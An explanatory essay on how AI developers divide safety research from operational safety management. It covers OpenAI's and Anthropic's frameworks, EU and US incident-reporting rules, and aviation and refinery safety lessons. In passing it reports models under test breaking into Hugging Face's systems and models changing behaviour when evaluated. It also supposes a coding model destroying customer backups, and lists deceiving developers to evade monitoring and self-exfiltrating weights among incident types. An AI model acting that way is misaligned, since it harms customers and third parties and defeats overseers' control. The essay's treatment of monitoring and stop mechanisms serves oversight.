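# Separating safety research from operational safety management at AI developers

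## Studying model risks and running a safe operation

AI developers do two kinds of work under the name of safety. Some staff study what a model might do wrong, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving its users. Others are responsible for running the company's models day and night without causing harm. They decide when to release a new version, who may alter it, who monitors it and who takes it down when something goes wrong. People who care equally about safety disagree about whether a company should make these separate functions with separate owners.

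Safety research produces knowledge about model risks. It includes evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do), alignment research (work on getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave). Operational safety management is the continuing work of running releases, access, monitoring, staffing and incident response to prevent harm from known and unknown hazards.

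Safety research and operational safety management differ in what they produce. Research produces findings, such as "the model deletes files without permission in 6 of 400 trials". Operational safety management produces decisions and actions, each taken by a named person at a specific time, such as the engineer on duty withdrawing an update at 03:10. A developer can make a correct finding and change nothing, or act promptly because of a mistake.

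In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues write that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the resulting risk depends largely on the company's processes for responding. The company may act quickly, or it may play down the finding in favour of other priorities. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This is an expert judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it suggests that the problem lies partly in how organisations operate and only partly in missing science.

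*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) already recommended that AI labs have deployment procedures, response plans with assigned roles and a chief risk officer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described the use of established risk management for frontier AI, the most capable models, as comparatively limited. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) contrasts the dominant, technical understanding of AI safety with system safety, a discipline that covers both engineering and organisation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies system safety methods to developers' internal use of their own models and reports risks that capability evaluations and alignment techniques do not cover. The analysis uses public sources and no operational data, so it identifies ways control could fail but does not establish whether those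 failures occur.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer of a coding assistant plans an update that lets the model work alone for hours inside customers' cloud accounts. Before release, researchers give the updated model 400 simulated maintenance jobs in which disk space runs out. In 6 of them, the model deletes backups that the customer asked it to keep. Engineers add a safeguard that holds every deletion command until the customer confirms it. The researchers repeat the 400 jobs and find no lost backups.

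If the model loses no backups in 400 simulated jobs, the researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the true loss rate is below about 0.75%. This is because, if the model loses backups in a fraction *p* of jobs, the chance of seeing no loss in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Customers run some 2,000 such jobs a day, so the result is compatible with as many as 15 losses a day. This estimate assumes that real jobs resemble the simulated ones. The researchers can report the upper bound and the assumption, but these don't settle whether the company should release the model.

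On Thursday the head of product approves the update for a tenth of customers, where the same ceiling means at most one or two losses a day. She requires a monitor that counts vanished backups, whatever the cause. If it counts more than three in a day, the engineer on duty must restore the old version unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the model is not responsible. The engineering team then releases the update under change control, the rule that nobody alters a live system until named people have reviewed the change and have a way to undo it.

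At 02:40 on Sunday the count reaches five and an alert wakes the engineer on duty. This is escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with the power to act on it. He sees that all the losses come from customers of one cloud provider, but he cannot tell whether the model or the customers' own scripts caused them. At 03:10, still unsure, he restores the old version. This prevents further losses but does not recover the lost data, so he also wakes a colleague in customer support, who warns the affected customers while the provider can still retrieve their data.

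On Monday the researchers find the cause. The model set the backups' retention period to zero, and the provider's system then deleted them. The model never issued a deletion command, so the safeguard had none to hold.

| Step | Knowledge it takes | Who could own it | What fails if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk study | How to design trials, and how far the results carry over to real use | A research team, testers in the product team or an outside firm | The company releases the update unaware that the model deletes backups |
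| Release approval | The findings, the number of customers exposed, the cost of delay | The head of product, a release committee or a head of operational safety | The update goes out on its planned date and without conditions |
| Going live | How the live system fits together and how to reverse a change | The engineering team or a dedicated release team | Someone slips in an unreviewed change, or nobody can undo a bad one |
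| Monitoring | What normal use looks like, and which harm the study points to | The team that runs the product or a separate monitoring team | Losses continue until customers complain |
| Night-time alert | What the alert means and what the person on duty may do | An engineer, a duty manager or a shared rota with researchers | The alert sits in a mailbox, or reaches someone who must first find a superior |
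| Withdrawal and return | How to restore the old version, whom to warn, which records to keep, what would justify a new release | The head of product, an incident lead or a head of operational safety | Harm continues, evidence disappears, or the same fault comes back |

The easiest task to overlook, which no row of the table covers, is turning a research finding into an alert rule. Here, somebody had to convert "deletes backups in 6 of 400 jobs" into a signal to count, a threshold and a time limit. A researcher may not know what the monitors can record, and an engineer may never have read the study. If the monitor had counted deletion commands, which is the obvious way to read the finding, no alert would have sounded on Sunday.

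### The terms of safety management

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. *Safety Management Systems* (2025), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires airlines to run a safety management system (SMS) and gives commuter airlines and many aircraft manufacturers until May 2027 to do the same. An SMS is an organisation-wide set of policies, named responsibilities, risk controls, checks and training for managing safety. The rule defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as the predicted severity of a hazard's effects combined with their likelihood. In the example, the model's power over customers' backups is a hazard, and the risk depends on how many backups it might destroy and what they were worth.

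The rule also requires each company to name one accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. The company must state which levels of management may accept a risk. If it needs an emergency plan, the plan must delegate authority down through the organisation. The head of product accepted a risk on Thursday, and the engineer on duty used delegated authority on Sunday. The head of product would count as an accountable executive only if she also controlled the budget and staffing of the monitor and the night rota. She would not qualify if another department could cut the night shift.

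ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, includes management of change, a broader counterpart to change control, among the elements of a safety management system (SMS). The FAA has companies analyse risk whenever they introduce or revise a system or write a new operating procedure, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before putting a new control in place.

Line managers direct the work itself, rather than advising on it or checking it. The SM ICG, an international group of aviation regulators, calls it a major misconception that the safety manager is entirely responsible for an organisation's safety (*The Safety Manager's Role in Safety Management Systems*, 2022). Line managers are best placed to spot hazards in their own areas and remain responsible for monitoring those hazards. The safety manager analyses, advises and passes information between line managers and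 senior management, with enough independence from the operating departments to resist pressure. Under this model, executives make financial decisions and operational managers make operational ones, so an aviation safety department does not own the risks it reports on.

At many AI developers, the closest equivalent is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and approvals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks describe how a developer plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models before and during deployment. They differ in their risk thresholds, how often the developer tests and what it promises to do about a bad result. The developers' company structures also differ.

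### Where research and operation overlap

A single evaluation regularly yields both a research finding and an operational decision. Casper and colleagues treat evaluations as an unfinished research field, because current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability and some models recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Yet developers already rely on evaluations to prepare releases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the company evaluates models before public release to measure their capabilities and design the safeguards they need.

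These uses call for different test designs. A researcher wants to rewrite a test once it stops being informative, and may spend another month on a strange result. Someone preparing a release wants a fixed procedure, a pass mark agreed in advance and an answer before the release date. A team that serves both purposes has to decide which one takes priority when they conflict.

Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a harder problem because the test is itself a hazardous operation. To learn the most that a model can do, testers give it tools and switch off safeguards that protect the public. They do this in the research environment, the internal computers on which a developer trains and tests models, rather than in production, where customers use them. The tests can harm outsiders even though no customer is involved, so they are not purely research. During such tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models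 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed intrusions by their own models in pre-release testing.

A dangerous test therefore needs the same oversight as the coding assistant's update, including someone to approve it, someone to monitor it and someone authorized to stop it at night. A developer that adopted the FAA's triggers for risk analysis would review a new test environment the way it reviews a new product.

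Operations also produce knowledge. Sunday's alert exposed a failure that 800 simulated jobs had missed, and the FAA requires companies to investigate incidents and analyse their operating data for similar reasons. Casper and colleagues want studies of the organisation's internal processes that leave safeguards absent or too weak. The definitions classify tasks, so one person may do both kinds of work. A researcher who designs a test and then decides whether to let it continue is doing safety research and operational safety management in the same shift, and the dispute is over whether she should.

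### Four meanings of "separation"

People who argue for or against separation can have quite different arrangements in mind. In the mildest, different people handle research and operations, though they may be on the same team. The researcher who ran the 400 jobs does not carry the duty phone, and the engineer who does has trained for incidents.

With different managers, the engineer on duty reports to someone other than the head of product, so the head of product does not set his workload or decide on his promotion. With different budgets, the head of product cannot move money from monitoring and the night rota to a new feature when a deadline slips.

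Dividing decision rights is a separate matter. A decision right is a named person or body's recognised power to make a particular decision, and a company can divide these rights finely. In its plan after the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its restoration.

In practice, an organization can have one of these arrangements without the others. The engineer in the example works for the head of product, on her budget, but still has the right to withdraw her update. An aviation safety manager may report directly to the accountable executive and be independent of the operating departments, yet have no right to make their decisions. A developer could likewise set up a safety department with its own head and funds without changing who makes decisions about releases. Evidence for separation therefore has to match the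 meaning of separation in dispute. If trained incident staff handle night alerts better than researchers do, that is a reason to use different people, but it is little help in deciding how to arrange budgets.

### Three positions

Under the first position, a senior person outside research is responsible for operational safety and has staff, a budget and the right to stop a release or withdraw a model. Its supporters regard running a safe operation as a separate profession that research managers lack the training and time to practise.

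The second keeps safety work inside the research and product teams, whose line managers are responsible for the risks of what their teams build. Its supporters argue that these teams know the system best, and that a separate department would learn of hazards late and lead other staff to treat safety as someone else's job.

Under the third arrangement, checkers should not depend for their pay, promotion or budget on the people they check, whoever runs the operation. This can be combined with either of the other arrangements, since a developer can employ checkers who report elsewhere whether or not it has a separate head of operational safety.

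## How AI developers assign the work, and what the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. At both companies, specialists assess the risk and the chief executive makes the decision, jointly with one other officer at Anthropic. Their main safety frameworks contain much less about who runs the models after release and who responds when something goes wrong. Neither framework creates a single head of operational safety.

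Legislators have begun to fill that gap. The European Union and California require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. A company can meet the reporting deadlines only if someone there recognises an incident, investigates it and files the report.

### Release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

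Before a release, staff run automated evaluations and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report describing how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

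The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. They can do so without waiting for the group. The same person appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse them.

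OpenAI also makes the chief executive or a designee responsible for providing the framework's resources. The same person therefore accepts the risk and provides the means to control it, much as the FAA expects of an accountable executive. But the role covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring people in the thousands, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The loss of the backups in the hypothetical coding assistant example falls far below that level. The group would review the update if it might take the model over a new threshold, but it would examine risks from weapons, hacking and self-improvement, and someone else would have to decide about the backups.

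The framework also requires several controls from operational safety management for models with High capability. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure, there must be a procedure for undoing those changes, and on-call staff must watch for security incidents around the clock. The framework lists these controls under security, whose main purpose is to keep intruders and disloyal insiders away from the models.

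The 2025 revision gave safety drills a lower priority, and OpenAI said it would rely instead on continuous red-teaming and tests of its safeguards. This replaces rehearsal with something closer to research. Red-teaming can show whether an attacker gets past a filter, but it may not show whether the engineer on duty knows whom to alert, which a drill would test.

### Incident response at OpenAI

In May 2026 the company added a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the new laws. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation and the newer document applies parts of it to specific legal obligations. The two documents define severe harm differently. The Governance Framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so an accident that killed 100 people would count as severe under that framework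 but not under the Preparedness Framework.

The Governance Framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Reports may come from automated monitoring, employees, customers, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the harm and look for the root cause. The company separately analyses whether it must inform the authorities, and may hold a review afterwards to record lessons and any fixes still to be made.

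OpenAI doesn't name an executive in this document as the owner of the plan. It assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and to OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. An engineer reading the document would learn which company a regulator could fine, but not whom to call.

OpenAI also keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and some events could fall under both. When a model under test breaks into another company's computers, the event is both an intrusion for the security team to handle and a case of a model acting outside its instructions, which concerns the safety team. Someone has to decide early which plan applies, or run both.

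### Training runs and internal tests at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 led OpenAI to write rules for work done long before release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

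Under the new arrangement, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so whoever controls the computing budget also influences how much of the research is monitored.

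The 30-minute rule rightly calls for a pause when there is doubt, but it is less clear who carries out the rule. In the coding example, one engineer had the duty and the power to withdraw the update. OpenAI's post places the expectation on three teams jointly and does not name one to decide if they disagree or if each assumes that another has acted.

In September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI aims for that level of rigour but has not yet reached it. Its early guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

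A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the guidelines divide the work:

- The documentation covers the model's training, its containment and the live monitoring.
- A different team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
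- The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. On paper, they keep research managers responsible for incidents and give a head of safety a separate right to stop the work, two arrangements that people often present as alternatives. They also give safety leaders more formal power over a training run than over a release, where the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

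The means of stopping a run have improved too. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and the output also halts if the system fails. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Both that stop and the guidelines' automatic pause after an unacknowledged priority alert work even if nobody is awake. When a person has to decide whether to stop a run, the 35 seconds do not include the time they take to decide.

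OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework to bring these safeguards together. Its internal organisation has also changed, though the extent is disputed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the *Financial Times* described the preparedness team as disbanded in July, and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's responsible officer and Risk Reports

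Anthropic gives more authority to a named safety officer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, interprets its wording and receives reports of violations.

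Anthropic's officer helps make decisions, whereas an aviation safety manager only advises. This gives the officer real power, but the same person then interprets the rules and approves decisions made under them. Anthropic's reporting channels partly address this problem. Staff can report a violation, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

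The company promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it and update the board every quarter. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision of the detailed reporting policy, published in March, added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These measures help an employee who believes the company is breaking its own policy, but an engineer who sees a test going wrong at night needs a faster response than an investigation.

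The Alignment, Frontier Red Team and Safeguards teams do much of the underlying safety work. The Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The Safeguards team builds and runs defences against misuse, so it does both research and operations. Under the policy, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, but the policy does not divide duties among these teams.

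A Risk Report describes the threats Anthropic considers, what its models can do, which protections are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Other staff comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans may proceed. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the company's directors.

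If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This extra approval is sensible because competitive pressure is most likely to shape the reasoning in such a case.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. A public release of a significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis. This schedule suits a broad assessment of the company's risks, but it can't replace the approvals, alert rules and withdrawal plans that a particular release needs on a given day.

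For models that Anthropic uses only internally, any public explanation comes after the officer's approval. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must also explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. At a minimum, these rules cover models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. A short internal trial of a less capable model may never appear in a report.

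About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can request such a review at any time and approves the choice of reviewers.

In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, concluded that it needed to track compliance better, and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. The researchers may well have been right to want the extra days, but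 the episode illustrates that scheduling safety tests is itself operational work, which someone other than the testers may need to manage.

### The assignments compared

The table sets the two companies' arrangements side by side, using the documents described above.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Studying risks | Preparedness and other safety staff, with outside experts | Alignment, Frontier Red Team and Safeguards teams |
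| Recommending on a release | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues who comment on it |
| Approving a release | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Approving a frontier training run | Senior research and safety leaders, each with a veto (guidelines of September 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, where the risk assessment bears on development |
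| Responding to incidents | Response teams under the incident response plan; the leader of a training run answers for incidents in that run | Not assigned in the Responsible Scaling Policy; separate documents cover legal duties |
| Checking | The board and its Safety and Security Committee; auditors with access to training safety cases | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an annual procedural review and outside reviewers of some Risk Reports |

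Other developers' 2025 frameworks follow a similar pattern but give less detail about who does what. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigned approval of response plans to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. That September, it extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to include large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

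Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 assigns deployment decisions to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, subject to internal audit and board oversight. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, research and product teams review the remaining risk before a leadership team approves the release or asks for more work. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead proposed an owner for each major risk, such as loss of control. This makes it clear who is responsible for each risk, but a single incident can involve several risks, so someone still has to take charge of the whole incident.

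### The EU's Code of Practice

The most specific public text on who should hold which duty is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary and gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

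Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the system works. The code also describes an arrangement that the authorities will presume to be sufficient. Under this arrangement, a board committee or other independent body oversees the risks. Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors these executives and may not also run research or product development. Internal or external auditors provide the assurance.

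This is close to the three lines model, which divides risk duties among those who do the work, those who support and challenge them, and internal auditors who report to the board. The code's most important choice for the debate over separation is to leave incident response with research and product executives and assign separate people to monitor them. A developer that gave operational safety to an independent department could still comply, since signatories may adapt the arrangement to their own structure. But it would have to explain its choice without the presumption.

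The time a signatory has for its first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

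The time limit for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If the company sells a model in the EU, the code covers the model's whole life, including development before release. A model that the company uses only for its own internal processes generally falls outside the Act.

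### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. The law lets each company decide who is responsible for this work, and a developer can comply without naming an individual.

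The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

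The last kind excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These definitions leave out many incidents. If a model under test breaks into another company's servers and nobody is hurt, California requires the developer to report it only if the damage is catastrophic, which for property means more than $1 billion, or if the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The EU code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. A company that operates in both places therefore needs someone who can classify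 an incident under both sets of rules during the investigation.

SB 53 covers more of what happens inside the company than the AI Act does. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI accordingly applies its Governance Framework to some internal deployments, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff report serious dangers anonymously.

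New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives large developers less time, 72 hours, to report a critical safety incident to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and after amendments in 2026 it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each of these deadlines starts when somebody at the company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. None of the three texts sets a deadline for a person to look at an alert. A developer with nobody on duty from Friday evening to Monday morning might still report on time, because it learned of the incident late. But deadlines of two or three days push companies towards weekend cover, since an investigation that starts on Saturday may have to produce a report by Monday.

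### Who is on duty, and who may stop a test

The published arrangements are most precise about decisions that senior people make in office hours with a report in front of them, and become vaguer the less time there is to decide. OpenAI requires round-the-clock staff for security incidents and pages three teams about a dangerous training run, but its August post gives no staffing levels, shift patterns or training requirements for the people who respond. Anthropic's policy has no on-call arrangements. It does include a plan to log all critical development work when models can automate AI research, and to have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. Someone with the authority to act will need to read each warning from that search.

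Employees below the top of the company have a similarly uncertain right to stop an internal test. OpenAI's senior reviewers can veto a training run, and its Control Room can carry out a stop in seconds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse approval. A junior researcher who notices at night that a model has found a way out of its test environment needs to know whether she may halt the run herself, and whether her manager will back her if the alarm is false and the pause loses a week of computing time.

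## The case for a separate owner of operational safety

An airline has to decide in advance whether someone in the junior researcher's position may stop the work. US rules require it to define what its managers and employees are accountable for, and to delegate emergency authority before an emergency happens. Supporters of a separate owner of operational safety believe AI developers need similar arrangements, managed by a senior person outside research.

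Research managers build their careers on discoveries and better models. Filling night shifts, rehearsing emergencies and chasing unanswered alerts give them nothing to publish, and doing this work well produces no visible result. Someone whose whole job is operational safety has more reason to notice when these tasks are neglected, and the rest of the company knows whom to call. The argument also assumes that people can understand a hazard deeply and still handle it badly from day to day.

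Two proposals for AI developers cover parts of the case for a separate owner of operational safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommended a chief risk officer, and the EU's Code of Practice describes an executive outside research and product development who monitors the managers of risky work. That executive oversees the operation but doesn't run it, so the full case for a separate person to run it has to draw on safety management in aviation, oil refining and biological laboratories.

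### The four parts of a safety management system

Aviation regulators have described in detail the safety management system (SMS) that such an owner would run. The international rules are in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the latest changes, which apply from 26 November 2026. Annex 19 and the US rule, 14 CFR Part 5, both divide an SMS into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. The invented coding assistant can illustrate all four.

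The accountable executive signs the safety policy, and the company shares it with all staff. The policy sets safety objectives, commits resources, assigns duties and describes how employees report hazards. It also covers which behaviour can lead to discipline, and ICAO wants it to include when discipline will not follow. For the coding assistant, the company could promise in its policy that an engineer who withdraws an update in good faith will not be penalised if the concern proves unfounded.

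Risk management starts with a description of the system. The FAA has companies consider the system's purpose, surroundings, procedures, staff, equipment and interfaces, then look for hazards and design controls. The researchers who ran the 400 simulated jobs studied the model's deletion commands but overlooked the interface with the cloud provider. Someone working through the FAA's list would at least have had to ask what the provider's system did with settings that the model could change. The FAA also requires a company that finds a hazard to notify any outside contributor to its safety who could reduce the risk, which here would be the cloud provider.

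The company uses assurance to find out whether its controls work in practice. It monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and runs a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. The accountable executive reviews the results. If a control has failed or a new hazard has appeared, the company returns to risk management. Sunday's alert would have triggered that return, because backups vanished even though the safeguard worked as designed.

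Promotion means training and communication. New engineers would learn why the monitor counts vanished backups instead of deletion commands, so they would be less likely to break it later by trying to simplify it.

According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), assurance is the most active part of an airline's safety management system (SMS). An aircraft goes through a rigorous risk analysis before it enters service, so the airline's own risk management mainly extends that analysis. At an AI developer, evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability feed mostly into risk management. A company could therefore lead the world in safety research and still have only one of the four parts of an SMS working well. Regulators' SMS rules list much work that a research team has no particular reason to take on, although regulators' faith in these systems doesn't prove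 that they prevent accidents.

### Who answers, who owns the risk and who runs the system

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) distinguishes accountability, which nobody can delegate, from responsibility for particular tasks, which managers can delegate. The accountable executive, usually the chief executive, may delegate the daily running of the safety management system, but not the duty to fund it and set the limits of acceptable risk. The accountable executive also has the final say on stopping an operation.

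Within those limits, line managers own the risks of their operations. The budget and staff a manager controls determine how large a risk they may accept, and they must pass decisions about larger risks up. In the coding example, the chief executive might let the head of product accept a ceiling of two lost backups a day. Releasing the update to every customer, with a ceiling of 15 a day, would then need approval from someone more senior.

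The safety manager reports directly to the accountable executive and runs the safety management system, which includes organising the search for hazards, checking that fixes are made and training staff. ICAO prefers a safety manager who knows the operation but has no direct part in it, since anyone who helps to run it would have to assess their own work. Line managers remain responsible for the risks. SM ICG reports that regulators still find safety managers who lack the competence or authority for the job.

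This division of duties fits a head of operations who is separate from research, runs releases and test environments, and owns the risks of doing so. A safety manager would work alongside the head of operations, as in the table below. The division rules out a separate safety department that takes over every risk from the people doing the work.

| Role | Duty in an aviation SMS | Possible holder at an AI developer |
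|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | Sets risk limits, funds the controls, has the final say on stopping | Chief executive |
| Line manager | Finds hazards in the operation, accepts risks up to a limit, passes larger ones up | Head of operations, covering releases, test environments, monitoring and the night rota |
| Safety manager | Runs the SMS, analyses risks, follows up on fixes, advises | Head of safety management, reporting to the chief executive |
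| Designer | Studies how the product can fail and tells those who will operate it | Research teams |

Aviation offers only indirect support for separating research from operations. Airlines fly aircraft that other companies designed, so no airline had to decide whether its designers should also run its flights. The industry standard *Implementing a Safety Management System in Design, Manufacturing and Maintenance Organizations* (AIA, AIA-B, AIA-C, ASD and GAMA, 2025) explains that designers and manufacturers contribute to safety through the product they deliver into operation. An AI developer, by contrast, both designs and operates its models, and some of its experiments are themselves hazardous operations.

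Research reactors are a closer match. Licensed operators run the reactor, and scientists who want to use it submit their experiments for approval. An AI developer could similarly have an operations team run the environment for dangerous tests, and researchers would apply to use it. The researchers would still design the tests and interpret the results, while the operations team would decide whether the environment was secure enough and watch it overnight.

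The industry standard also warns against adding an SMS as a layer on top of existing management. A new head of operations would therefore have to take over decisions that research and product managers now make. If the job only adds another approval to each release, it slows the process and leaves the same managers in charge.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a processing unit. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the liquid had reached 158 feet when the control system showed about 8 feet. The liquid then escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 were in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit.

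People at the refinery knew it was dangerous, but BP lacked a way to turn this knowledge into action. The CSB records that "Texas City kills someone" was a key risk for 2005, and ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) cites the CSB's count of 23 deaths at the site in the previous 30 years.

At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP had cut its injury rate considerably and took this as a sign that its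 processes were safe too.

Injury rates and explosion risks can change independently. A refinery with a 2% chance of a major explosion each year has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without one. During that time, its managers can steadily reduce injuries with better boots and stricter driving rules, but they could not detect the 2% risk from the injury figures or the absence of explosions.

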